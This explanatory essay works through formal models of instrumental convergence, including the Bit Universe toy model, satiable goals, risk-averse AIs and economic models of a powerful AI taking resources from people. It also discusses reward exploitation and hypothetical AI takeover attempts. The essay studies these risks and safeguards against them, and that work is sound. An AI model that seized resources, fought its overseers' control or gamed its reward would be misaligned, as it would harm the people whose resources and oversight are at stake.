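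Thorstad thinks it plausible that an AI without any concern for people would treat them badly, but he finds this uninformative, and compares it to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. The arguments about AI catastrophe are supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that care about humanity. Thorstad takes Theorem 3 to show only that these agents will sometimes move resources from one region to another for a larger gain, as most decision-makers do and often should. That falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is a fair criticism of the theorems' scope, though Theorem 2 still shows that indifference alone can't be relied on to keep an agent away.

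The hope that AIs will spare the Earth is explicit in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), an essay by the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, one of the people Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer. Tipler argued that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicted that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that energy may be easier to collect in space, perhaps with solar panels in the asteroid belt, but reply that an agent can harvest both the asteroid belt and the Earth. To show that it would spare the Earth, one has to show that stripping the biosphere would take more resources than it yields.

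Their reply works for some goals and not for others. The baseline u already includes everything the agent can get from the rest of the universe. Suppose there is a second hill that nobody lives on, with enough stone for the bridge. Then u is 10, the first hill can't improve on it, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. Theorem 1 still allows the agent to quarry the first hill, but the agent has no reason to prefer doing so. For a satiable goal, Tipler may therefore be right that abundance elsewhere removes the motive. If the agent always has a use for more stone, the second hill only delays the quarrying of the first. Timing could also complicate both sides' arguments. If the items the agent needs for space travel come only from the region where people live, it has to get something from that region before it can reach the others.

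### Trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat trade as another way of getting resources out of a region. They predict that an agent will trade and cooperate only as long as this yields more than force or other means would. Waser holds that cooperation makes capable minds ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this intuition holds only when trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, and the same reply applies to Hall. They consider that a reasonable assumption as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity. It fails if the machine gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that humans can't stop it. The machine might then cover the land with robotic laboratories, with little regard for whether people could still live there.

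Waser's position leaves more room for design than this exchange suggests. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, he warned that a machine with a self of its own could pose an existential risk if built without a good blueprint. In his view, a critical early decision was whether to require moral emotions that the machine could change no more easily than people can change theirs. This proposal concerns the contents of the utility function, and the region model doesn't count against it.

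The model also doesn't establish that force would serve an agent better than trade. Theorem 2 doesn't distinguish between them, since a merchant and a looter both take non-null actions. An attack that burns fuel or loses equipment is not a cheap lunch, because it doesn't return all the resources it used, so the comparison has to include those losses. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that both researchers were affiliated with, includes this condition in its summary of the result. It states that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are useful enough to outweigh those used in extraction. The model can represent the resources used, but it doesn't include an estimate of how large that amount would be when the resources being taken belong to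 people who resist.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest two ways to avoid the danger. Designers could refrain from building powerful agents that maximize a utility function, or they could choose a utility function that assigns higher utility when the human region develops in ways people like. Herbert Simon proposed an early version of the first idea in 1956, in which an agent "satisfices" by carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because an agent could pass the threshold by building a powerful maximizer to do the work. Thorstad proposes that an agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic and multiply the act's utility by it. The theorems don't cover such an agent, because the value it gives an act doesn't depend only on the final states of the regions. This doesn't settle whether anyone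 could train a machine to make that estimate honestly.

### What the agent knows and where it stands

Benson-Tilsen and Soares name two main limits of their model. The first is that the agent always finds the best strategy, which they say amounts to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. The second is that real programs rely on approximations, so the theorems may have little bearing on which plans a particular program will discover. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system that approximates maximization to strip a region if a true maximizer would, as long as it can figure out how. That condition matters because the model can't be used to calculate when a system becomes capable enough.

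The assumption also removes one of the best-known reasons for acquiring resources. Minsky's machine seeks more computers because it has not yet found its proof, whereas the agent in the region model has already worked out the best strategy and needs no computing power to think. Benson-Tilsen and Soares hope that a version with a limited reasoner would reveal further convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning facts that are hard to compute and becoming more rational.

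The other limit is that the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. It has no body in any region, and the model's laws give it a special status, which makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to study. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe makeshift solutions. The agent could "die" when certain regions enter certain states, after which none of its actions would have any effect. To represent getting faster computers, the agent could at first be able to act only once every hundred steps, then act more often after acquiring certain resources. The model can include other agents only if the agent has some general method of predicting what they will do, and it doesn't specify how the agent should reason about rivals that are trying to predict it in turn.

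Turner (2018) recommended the paper as readable and explained it in an online post, *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*. To calculate the agent's stock when it receives outside supplies, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the supplies P(t) to the result of the ordinary rule. Turner asked whether they should have added the resources left unused. The formula is correct, because the ordinary rule already carries over unused resources.

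The definitions have a gap that Turner didn't list. As written, they let a lunch draw on the agent's starting stock, but the compatibility test checks only the supplies P(t). A "free" lunch could then use the cart when the agent needs it at the river, so it would not be compatible with every strategy. The proofs work if each lunch starts with nothing and uses only its supplies and whatever it has produced itself.

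Turner also wrote that he was surprised to see the instrumental convergence hypothesis "formulated and proven", and that the paper had slightly raised his estimate of the risk from unfriendly AI. A commenter objected that nobody can prove the hypothesis because it is not a mathematical fact, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had written down a toy model in which something like instrumental convergence happens. The commenter expected the same thing to happen in a wide class of toy models and to matter in reality, but wanted to know how sensitive the result is to changes in the model. Turner agreed and added a qualification to the post.

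## A small numerical example and its hidden assumptions

We can test how much the region model's result depends on its assumptions by solving a small case by hand and then changing the assumptions one at a time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide suitable rules in a toy example they call the Bit Universe.

### The Bit Universe

Every region has m bits, each of which is a 0, a 1 or an X. The 0 and the 1 stand for two ordered arrangements of matter, and the X stands for disorder. At each time step, the agent may burn up to one bit in each region. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent may also flip up to one bit per region at each step, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Each flip uses up one unit of energy, which the agent must have assigned to that region.

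The agent likes 1s. It gives each region i a weight wᵢ, which is zero or more, and its utility is the weighted number of 1s when the universe ends:

U = w₁ × (1s in region 1) + w₂ × (1s in region 2) + … + wₙ × (1s in region n).

A 0 has no value in itself, but the agent can burn it as fuel or use energy to turn it into a 1.

Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight, and the other regions together contain at least m 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in h, or all but one. They show that any strategy that leaves at least two bits of h unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains outside h, the agent can burn one of the unburned bits and use the energy to flip that 0. If no 0 remains outside h, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because the m − 2 or fewer bits it burned in h could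 not have supplied enough energy for m flips. It could have burned a bit of h instead and, if the bit it kept outside h was a 0, used another unburned bit of h to flip it to a 1.

An agent with a positive weight on h doesn't ignore the region either. Its optimal strategies leave at most one 0 there, because if two remained, the agent could burn one and flip the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave h alone, whatever its values.

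### Eight bits

The proof uses no actual scores, and the following example and its arithmetic are not from the paper. Region a holds four 0s, and the agent gains 1 for each 0 that becomes a 1. Region h holds four 1s, which are worth nothing to the agent.

If the agent uses only region a, it has to burn two of its 0s to flip the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the four bits in h, it can flip all four 0s, and it scores 4. With E units of energy from h, where E is between 0 and 4, its best score is

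(4 + E)/2, rounded down.

One bit from h adds nothing to the score. The agent uses it to flip one 0, burns a second 0 to flip a third, and has one 0 left over, for a score of 2. Two bits raise the score to 3. Each pair of bits from h therefore saves one 0 in region a from being burned, so a bit of h is worth half a point on average as fuel.

Now suppose each 1 in h is worth w to the agent. Leaving h alone gives 2 + 4w, burning two of its bits gives 3 + 2w, and burning all four gives 4. The agent burns everything when w is below 0.5 and nothing when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three plans score 4. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The best score without h is 2, the best and worst states of h differ by 4w, and the condition 4 > 2 + 4w holds when w is below 0.5. The thresholds match exactly here because burning all four bits leaves h in its worst state and every pair of bits has the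 same value as fuel.

When w is above 0.5, the agent leaves h unchanged, which contradicts the remark that it never does. The remark is true of regions that start with two or more 0s, but h starts with four 1s, so the agent has nothing to improve there. A larger region would rarely start with so few 0s by chance. For 100 random bits, the probability of fewer than two 0s is about 8 in 10²⁹.

The threshold also depends on what else the agent can use for energy. Thorstad restates the rules so that only 1s yield energy. Region a then can't fuel itself, so the agent scores 0 without h and spares h only if w is above 1.

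Thorstad also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. They could give the human region, h, a large weight, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into it from less favored regions. He doesn't see this as obviously bad, but a large weight on h only makes 1s there more valuable, and the people who live there may want something else. Suppose h starts as 1010 and its residents like that pattern. If 1s are worth the same in both regions, there are six 0s in total, and the best plan burns three and flips three. This plan scores 5 and leaves neither of the residents' 0s in place. If the weight on h is raised to 10, the agent turns the region into 1111.

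Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this kind of mismatch in reality because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't support that claim. Whether designers can give a machine preferences close to the residents' depends on how people build AI systems.

A weight can also be too low in two ways, which Thorstad describes for AI systems in general. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent cares much less about human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values another goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the agent's concern about disempowerment. In the eight-bit case, a w of 0.1 would be underweighting. A w of 1 looks ample, but if each 1 in region a were worth 10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 5 and the agent would burn all of h.

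### Goals that need only part of the universe

Suppose there are ten regions of four bits each. The agent still cares only about the four 0s in region a and is indifferent to h and the eight others. It needs 4 units of energy, and 36 bits are available outside a.

Every optimal strategy now burns at least four of the 36 bits. But Theorem 2 no longer applies to any particular region, because the others can supply all the energy, as with the second hill that had enough stone for the bridge. If the agent picked four bits at random, it would leave h untouched about 61 percent of the time. If it gave h even a tiny weight, it would always burn something else.

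The published result avoids this because the agent cares about every region except h. Suppose the nine regions other than h hold four 0s each, and a 1 in any of them is worth 1. The agent scores 18 without h's bits and 20 with them, so every optimal strategy burns all four. The prediction that an agent will take every available resource therefore depends on its having a goal that can use them all.

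*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems will probably have such goals. People want only so much oxygen, but they also want to make the world better, so their preferences taken together are insatiable. An AI with many goals is likewise insatiable if even one of them always has a use for more resources.

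A small change to the ten-region case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all 36 bits outside region a are 0s, and the agent values each 1 outside a at 0.001. It burns 4 of the 36 bits for region a, then burns 16 of the remaining 32 to flip the other 16 to 1s. Its score is 4.016. The agent burns or flips 32 of the 36 bits because of a minor preference that contributes 0.4 percent of its score.

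But a preference this weak is easy to outweigh. If the agent left h alone, it would lose two 1s elsewhere, worth 0.002, so valuing h's current state at slightly more than that would be enough to protect h. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that an AI might not have to give up much to spare humanity, but argues that it would have to give up something and would need a reason to do so. The disagreement is then about whether a trained system would have even a slight preference of the right kind.

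The same supplement adds that an AI content with a few solar systems would still begin its work on Earth. In the model, this means that h is closer than the other regions. Suppose the agent that cares only about region a can use energy from h at the next step, while energy from anywhere else takes four steps longer. If each step of waiting slightly lowers the agent's utility, every optimal strategy burns all of h, even though 32 other bits would have done just as well without the delay.

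### Goals that can be satisfied

With two regions again, an agent that wants only two 1s in region a can get them by burning either two of its own 0s or two bits of h. Both plans score 2, so taking from h now only ties with leaving it alone, as quarrying the hill did for the agent that wanted only a footbridge.

A satiable goal doesn't protect h if the agent can't reach that goal without using h. If the agent wants three 1s, it can score only 2 without h, and every optimal strategy burns at least two of h's bits.

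The agent may also make extra 1s in case some are lost. Suppose each 1 has a 10 percent chance of decaying before the final count, and the agent scores 2 if at least two are left and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is 1.62 if it makes two 1s, 1.94 if it makes three and 1.99 if it makes four. It therefore burns all of h again, just as an agent that kept checking whether it had met its goal would go on using energy. But the extra 1s now add much less to its score, so a weight on h above about 0.16 protects h completely, compared with 0.5 before. With a weight between about 0.02 and 0.16, the agent burns only two bits.

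Satiable goals have recently attracted interest as a safety measure. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should give an AI whatever it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control and satisfying it doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Its main example is an AI that wants high scores from its grader. If the developers guarantee it 99 percent of the best possible score, and it is 90 percent confident that they will keep their word, it has no reason to seize control to get a better score unless it thinks its chance of success is above about 89 percent.

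The proposal works only if most of what the AI wants takes few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90 percent easy to satisfy in this way and 10 percent ambitious. Once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part determines what the AI does, though the AI would still have something to lose if its developers caught it misbehaving. In the Bit Universe, an agent that already has its two 1s is similarly indifferent among plans that preserve them, so any other term in its utility function, however small, decides between those plans.

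It can also be hard to find out what would satisfy a system. When the essay's author offered rewards to the model Claude 4.6 Opus, it generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. The author made the donation.

Another difficulty is that an agent may satisfy a limited want in an unintended way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies homeostatic rewards, which pay an agent for reducing an internal need such as hunger. If the need at step t is d(t), the rewards over T steps add up to

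[d(0) − d(1)] + [d(1) − d(2)] + … + [d(T − 1) − d(T)] = d(0) − d(T),

because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent can't collect more relief than the need it started with. Even so, across several tasks, a standard learning agent exploited the signal directly instead of doing the work that the signal was supposed to encourage. The bound limits how much reward there is to collect, and it has no effect on where the agent gets it.

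### Losses, fees and failure

So far, the eight-bit agent has moved energy from h to a without loss. Suppose instead that half of it is lost on the way. Burning all four bits of h then delivers two units, for a score of 3 compared with 2 without h, so the agent still burns the whole region. Burning only two or three bits would deliver one usable unit, which adds nothing to the score. The loss does make h easier to protect, because the threshold for w falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

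If three quarters of the energy disappears, only one unit arrives and the agent no longer gains by burning h, but this is because the numbers are so small. With 400 zeros in region a and 400 ones in region h, the agent would gain even if 99 percent of the energy disappeared, because the remaining four units would raise its score from 200 to 202.

A fee that the agent must pay before entering h is a stronger deterrent. If the fee is one unit, the agent burns one of its own 0s to pay it and flips the other three with the energy from h. It scores 3, which is still better than the 2 it gets by staying out. If the fee is two units, it has only two 0s left to flip and scores 2, so it gains nothing by going in. If it could pay the two units afterwards, out of what it took, it would have two units left and score 3.

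The agent enters for a fee of one unit, even though doing so is not a cheap lunch. Working out how large the fee would be if the owners of h defended h would require a model that includes them.

Entering h might also fail. If it fails with probability p and leaves the agent with a score of 0, the expected score is 4(1 − p), which is better than a certain 2 only when p is below one half. At higher p, the agent stays out because a failed attempt would forfeit the 2 available from region a. If a failed attempt left region a intact, the agent could still score 2, so it would try at any p below 1.

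The threshold of one half also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth x is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where α measures how risk-averse the agent is. Applied to the score in the Bit Universe, this formula makes the agent enter h only if its chance of success is above 1/(1 + e^(−2α)). When α is close to 0, that is one half, as before. When α is 1, it is about 88 percent.

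The main example is a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe in exchange for cooperating. A risk-averse AI with α of 0.01 per dollar accepts an offer of about $394, even if it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that humans will pay. The offer, x dollars, has to satisfy 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. With α 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million.

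This agent is not satiable even though its utility has a ceiling, so if it could enter h with certainty, it would burn everything there at any value of α. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain of success. They hope to make deals with weaker systems before then and use those systems' work to align the stronger ones.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. With α at 0.01, it cooperates. With α at 1, it steals the $10, because it values $394 barely more than $10. It would then not try to take over, but its small thefts would be a nuisance. Thornley and MacAskill also consider aiming for AIs that don't care about resources at all. They say this might be better but expect it to be extremely difficult, partly because training tasks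 often reward getting resources.

Current models seem to be moving toward risk neutrality on their own. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models and was more risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices in even-odds lotteries like these may not predict what a model does as an agent.

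Training can push in the other direction. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, then tested it with astronomically large prizes. It chose the cautious "Cooperate" option 2.45 percent of the time before training and about two thirds of the time after training with the best methods. The change is large, but a system that gambles on a third of its chances to take over would not be safe for long.

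Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given it. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on gambles. For the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

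Some goals make an agent reckless. Suppose the eight-bit agent needs at least three 1s to survive and gets nothing for two. It is then certain to fail if it stays at home, so it enters h however small its chance of success. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, a 2025 conference paper, develops a theory of such survival pressure and describes conditions under which it makes an agent's incentives conflict with the aims of the person it works for.

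### How far ahead the agent looks

Energy from a burned bit is available only at the next step, so an agent has no use for it unless it looks at least two steps ahead. The best scores in the eight-bit case, for an agent that plans for a fixed number of steps and then stops, are as follows:

| Steps | Best score without h | Best score with h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
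| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The agent can flip only one bit per step in region a, and for the first three steps its own 0s provide all the energy it can use. It strictly prefers to use h only when it plans four or more steps ahead. A four-step plan needs at least two of h's bits, and a five-step plan needs all of them.

If an agent with a short horizon replans at every step, it can begin harmlessly and turn to h as soon as its own supplies run low. Suppose region a starts with five 0s and the agent looks two steps ahead. It burns one 0, then flips one while burning another, then flips one more. It now has one 0 left to flip and no fuel of its own except the 1s it has just made. Burning a bit of h and flipping the last 0 gains it a point, and it can find this plan by looking two steps ahead.

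*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more general case that also has a middle range, in which an agent is capable enough to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. It covers agents that maximize a stated goal which only roughly matches what their designers want. Unless the stated goal contains an astronomical amount of information about the real one, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe and does worse than if it had ignored the stated goal. A maximizer with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than if it had ignored the goal. The theorem is about general capability, whereas the eight-bit case limits only foresight.

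Designers could also limit how hard an agent searches, for example by building one that settles for a good-enough option, which Simon called satisficing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws on Simon to suggest that an AI agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do.

In the eight-bit case, an agent that accepts a score of 2 may never use h, or it may use up two of h's bits because its search found that plan first. An agent that requires a score of 3 has to use h. A low target therefore removes the need to take from h but gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

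A quantilizer chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the available plans. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, only one of which burns h, and that plan scores highest. A maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 percent picks it one time in a hundred. But if half the plans burned h and scored better than the rest, the quantilizer would burn h every time. Its protection depends on harmful plans being rare on the list.

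Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be cost-effective, since they limit an agent's planning on every task, even harmless ones. It also warns that a naive version of one related method could produce much less useful agents that can't plan for the long term. But some of what an agent loses under these limits is worth losing. In the eight-bit case, an agent that stops at 2 instead of 4 loses only the two points that would have come from h.

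### What the agent counts

Adding the regions' values together is also an assumption. Suppose the agent instead multiplies the number of 1s in a by the number in h. It scores 2 × 4 = 8 if it leaves h alone, 3 × 2 = 6 if it burns two of h's bits, and 0 if it burns them all. An agent like this leaves h alone because it wants both regions to do well. Thorstad mentions a related option from ethics, giving more weight to regions that are worse off.

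The agent might also object to taking things from h as such. If it loses F points for entering without permission, it burns h when F is below 2 and stays out when F is above 2. This one-off penalty doesn't grow with the stakes. With 400 0s in a and 400 1s in h, burning h would gain 200 points, so F would have to be above 200 to keep the agent out. A penalty for each burned bit does grow, and in this universe it is equivalent to a weight on the 1s in h, because burned bits stay burned. An outright ban on burning anything in h works at any scale, and the agent burns half of its own 0s instead.

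Thorstad's proposal to multiply an act's utility by γ, the probability that humans would judge it non-catastrophic, has the same problem of scale. Burning h is worth 4γ, compared with 2 for the safe option, so the agent refrains when γ is below 0.5. Multiplying by γ², which he also suggests, raises the threshold to about 0.71. But if burning h would bring in 400 points instead of 4, the agent would refrain under the first rule only if γ were below 0.005. His suggestion that the agent ignore any act whose γ falls below a fixed level doesn't weaken as the payoff grows.

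Current systems may not take such considerations into account. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, paid surprisingly little attention to legal or moral constraints when choosing between gambles and treated each one as an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to context.

Finally, suppose the agent loses c points for each step it takes. Using h takes five steps and gives 4 − 5c, while using only its own region, a, takes three steps and gives 2 − 3c. The agent burns all of h whenever c is below 0.8, and above that it does nothing. The penalty makes the agent choose its own region over h only when h is far away. If energy from h takes eight extra steps to arrive, using h gives 4 − 13c, and the agent prefers its own region once c is above 0.2.

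The following table changes one assumption at a time, always starting from the same case, with four 0s in region a, four 1s in region h and an agent that is indifferent to h.

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original case | Burns all of h and scores 4 instead of 2 |
| Indifference | Each 1 in h is worth w | Burns all of h if w is below 0.5, and none of it if w is above 0.5 |
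| Capacity | 36 bits outside region a, with a goal about a only | Needs four of the 36 bits, and no particular region has to supply them |
| Satiation | Two 1s are enough | Taking from h becomes a tie |
| Transfer | Half the energy is lost on the way | Burns all of h and scores 3 |
| Cost | Entry fee, paid in advance | Still enters for 1 unit and scores 3, but gains nothing at 2 units |
| Risk | Entry fails with probability p and leaves a score of 0 | Enters only if p is below 0.5, or below about 0.12 if it is risk-averse with α = 1 |
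| Foresight | Plans a limited number of steps | Strictly prefers to use h only from four steps on |
| Additive values | Multiplies the 1s in a and h | Leaves h alone and scores 8 |
| Indifference to means | Loses F points for entering h | Enters only if F is below 2 |
| Free time | Each step costs c points | Burns all of h if c is below 0.8, and otherwise does nothing anywhere |

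## Economic models in which other people hold the resources

In the Bit Universe, nobody defends the bits in h. The agent may have to pay a fee or risk failure, but the fee and the risk stay the same whatever it does. Most of the energy, matter and money in the real world belongs to people, who can defend it, sell it, move it or stop producing it. A few economists and legal scholars have built models that include such owners. In some of these models a powerful AI still takes everything, and in others it trades with the owners or collects a regular tribute instead.

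### The strongest agent in the jungle

In most economic models, people exchange goods voluntarily. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proposed a "jungle economy" in 2007, in which people differ in strength and the stronger take from the weaker. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) adds a single AI to this economy.

Each person in the model has a strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and holds f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with nothing. Someone who uses strength against a weaker person loses nothing by doing so, and people can't form alliances. An equilibrium is a division of the resources in which nobody would gain by taking more from someone weaker.

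Under Proposition 1, if the AI is stronger than every person and one more unit would still raise its utility when it already holds everything, the only equilibrium is the one in which it has all the resources. Gans omits the proof as trivial. If a person still held something, the AI could take it and gain, and nobody would be strong enough to take it back. An AI that has no use for the last unit will leave some resources for people.

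The second condition is strict, because an AI that can make paperclips only from metal has no use for forests. Gans therefore lets the AI spend resources on research that makes more kinds of matter usable. Suppose spending θ units on research makes 2√θ units usable. The AI does best by spending 1 unit to make 2 usable, for a net gain of 1. In a world with 10 units, the strongest agent leaves 8 alone because converting them would use up more than it would gain.

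### When power has a price

Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already the strongest. Gans then supposes that it starts with no strength and has to buy it. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and lets the AI take everything held by people weaker than y, so it ends up with

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

Under Proposition 2, the AI chooses y = 1 and takes from everyone if, at every level of strength, the next person holds more than it costs to become strong enough to rob them, or f(s) > c′(s). Gans's alternative condition is that the AI's gain grows ever more slowly but is still growing at y = 1. This is a special case of the first condition, because a gain that meets it must have been growing all along.

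Suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that f(s) = 1 and the world contains 1 unit in total. If strength s costs s²/4, its marginal cost is s/2, which is always less than the marginal gain of 1. The AI therefore robs everyone, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.75. If strength costs s² instead, its marginal cost is 2s, which reaches 1 at s = 0.5. An AI with the same preferences then robs only the weaker half of the population, spends 0.25 of the 0.5 it takes, and keeps 0.25.

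The AI also has to fund its own increases in strength. If stronger people are richer, with f(s) = 2s, and reaching strength s costs s/2, robbing everyone would leave the AI with 0.5. But reaching a strength of 0.1 costs 0.05 and brings in only 0.01, so an AI that starts with nothing can't fund the first increases. It needs at least 1/16 of the world's resources to get past the poorest people. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to get its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them.

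The people in this model spend nothing on defense and face the AI one at a time. If they formed an alliance with a strength of 2, beating it would cost the AI 2²/4 = 1 in the cheaper example, which is everything they own, so the AI would gain nothing by attacking. Proposition 2 therefore describes what an AI could profitably take from isolated people, and it probably overstates what an AI could take from a country with an army.

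### An AI with its own control problem

Up to this point the AI has bought power as if from a shop. Gans thinks that an AI would have to learn how to get power, and he adds two assumptions about how it would do so:

- A1: An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- A2: Improving power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

In Gans's model, a paperclip AI that wants more power has to build a specialist AI and switch it on. Gans assumes that the specialist's goal is power itself, so it spends everything it can get on becoming stronger. The paperclip AI is weaker, so the specialist takes its resources too, and no paperclips get made. A paperclip AI that understands this will not switch the specialist on (Proposition 3). It will still build research specialists, because they don't accumulate power and, by the same reasoning, won't build anything that does.

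Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that a paperclip AI therefore couldn't make humans worse off. Even if the first conclusion is right, the second doesn't follow, because an AI that buys up steel raises its price for everyone else who needs it.

A2 adds little, since it is nearly the claim that gaining power takes the ability to gain power. The result depends mostly on A1 and on the assumption that the specialist values power for its own sake. The paperclip AI might instead build a specialist that is good at gaining power but wants paperclips. By Gans's definition, an agent has a control problem only if the AI it switches on has different interests, is stronger, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone no stronger than it hold together. A specialist that shares the paperclip AI's goal doesn't have different interests, so Proposition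 3 no longer applies. Proposition 2 applies instead, so how much the AI takes again depends on the price of power.

Gans considers a similar case, a specialist whose goal is to hand resources over to its parent. He argues that it could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep accumulating power with resources the parent wanted for paperclips. Bostrom used the same reasoning about the machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The argument is decent for a specialist that only serves its parent, but weaker for one that wants paperclips itself, because it couldn't make paperclips from the resources it used for unnecessary power.

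Gans also discusses an AI that improves itself without building another AI and keeps its original goal. He says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, but that if it is, the AI takes over as in Proposition 2. He recommends that researchers concentrate on that question.

The argument also holds only if the risk of betrayal outweighs the potential gain. An expected utility maximizer doesn't need to be certain of loyalty, although Gans writes in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), a blog post explaining the paper, that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain that it could control what it builds. Suppose the AI can get 0.01 of the world's resources through trade, would end up with 0.75 if it built a loyal specialist, and would get nothing if the specialist betrayed it. If its utility is the amount it holds, it builds the specialist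 whenever the chance of loyalty is above 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3 percent. A risk-averse AI would demand better odds, as it would before a takeover attempt, but the paperclip maximizer that worries people isn't risk-averse.

### Whether an AI could trust its successor

People can't write down everything they value, so it is hard for them to give an AI their values. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI would have little advantage over people in passing on its goal, even though that goal is already a piece of code that it can copy. He praises Gans's paper but calls its assumptions strong and, citing a review of AI safety papers from 2017, highly debatable. His own argument does not need A1, and it covers an AI that retrains itself or edits its own code as well as one that builds a successor.

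One of Salib's reasons is that a copied goal may refer to whoever holds it. If an AI's reward counts only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same reward counts only its own. The two then compete for steel, and the successor is better at competing. Salib expects most AIs to have goals of this kind, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little from its training.

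His other reason is that an AI may not value what its code rewards. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people care about food and sex for their own sake. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might likewise come to value bending metal into that shape. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The first AI would regard this as a disaster, even though there would be more paperclips. It couldn't prevent this by copying its real goal, because that goal would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

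Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open locked chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good idea. When the researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves. The agent was also gathering resources it couldn't use, which a model of a perfect maximizer would not predict.

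Instead of retraining, an AI could run a million exact copies of itself. This avoids the problem of unreadable goals, and also the problem of rivalry if the AI cares how many paperclips exist and not who makes them. Salib replies that large organizations often behave in ways that none of their members wanted. That is true of companies and governments, but their members start out with different aims, unlike exact copies. He also grants that faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement for the AI, though the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. These exceptions matter a great deal for resource acquisition. A million copies can earn or steal far more than one can, even if none of them is cleverer than the original.

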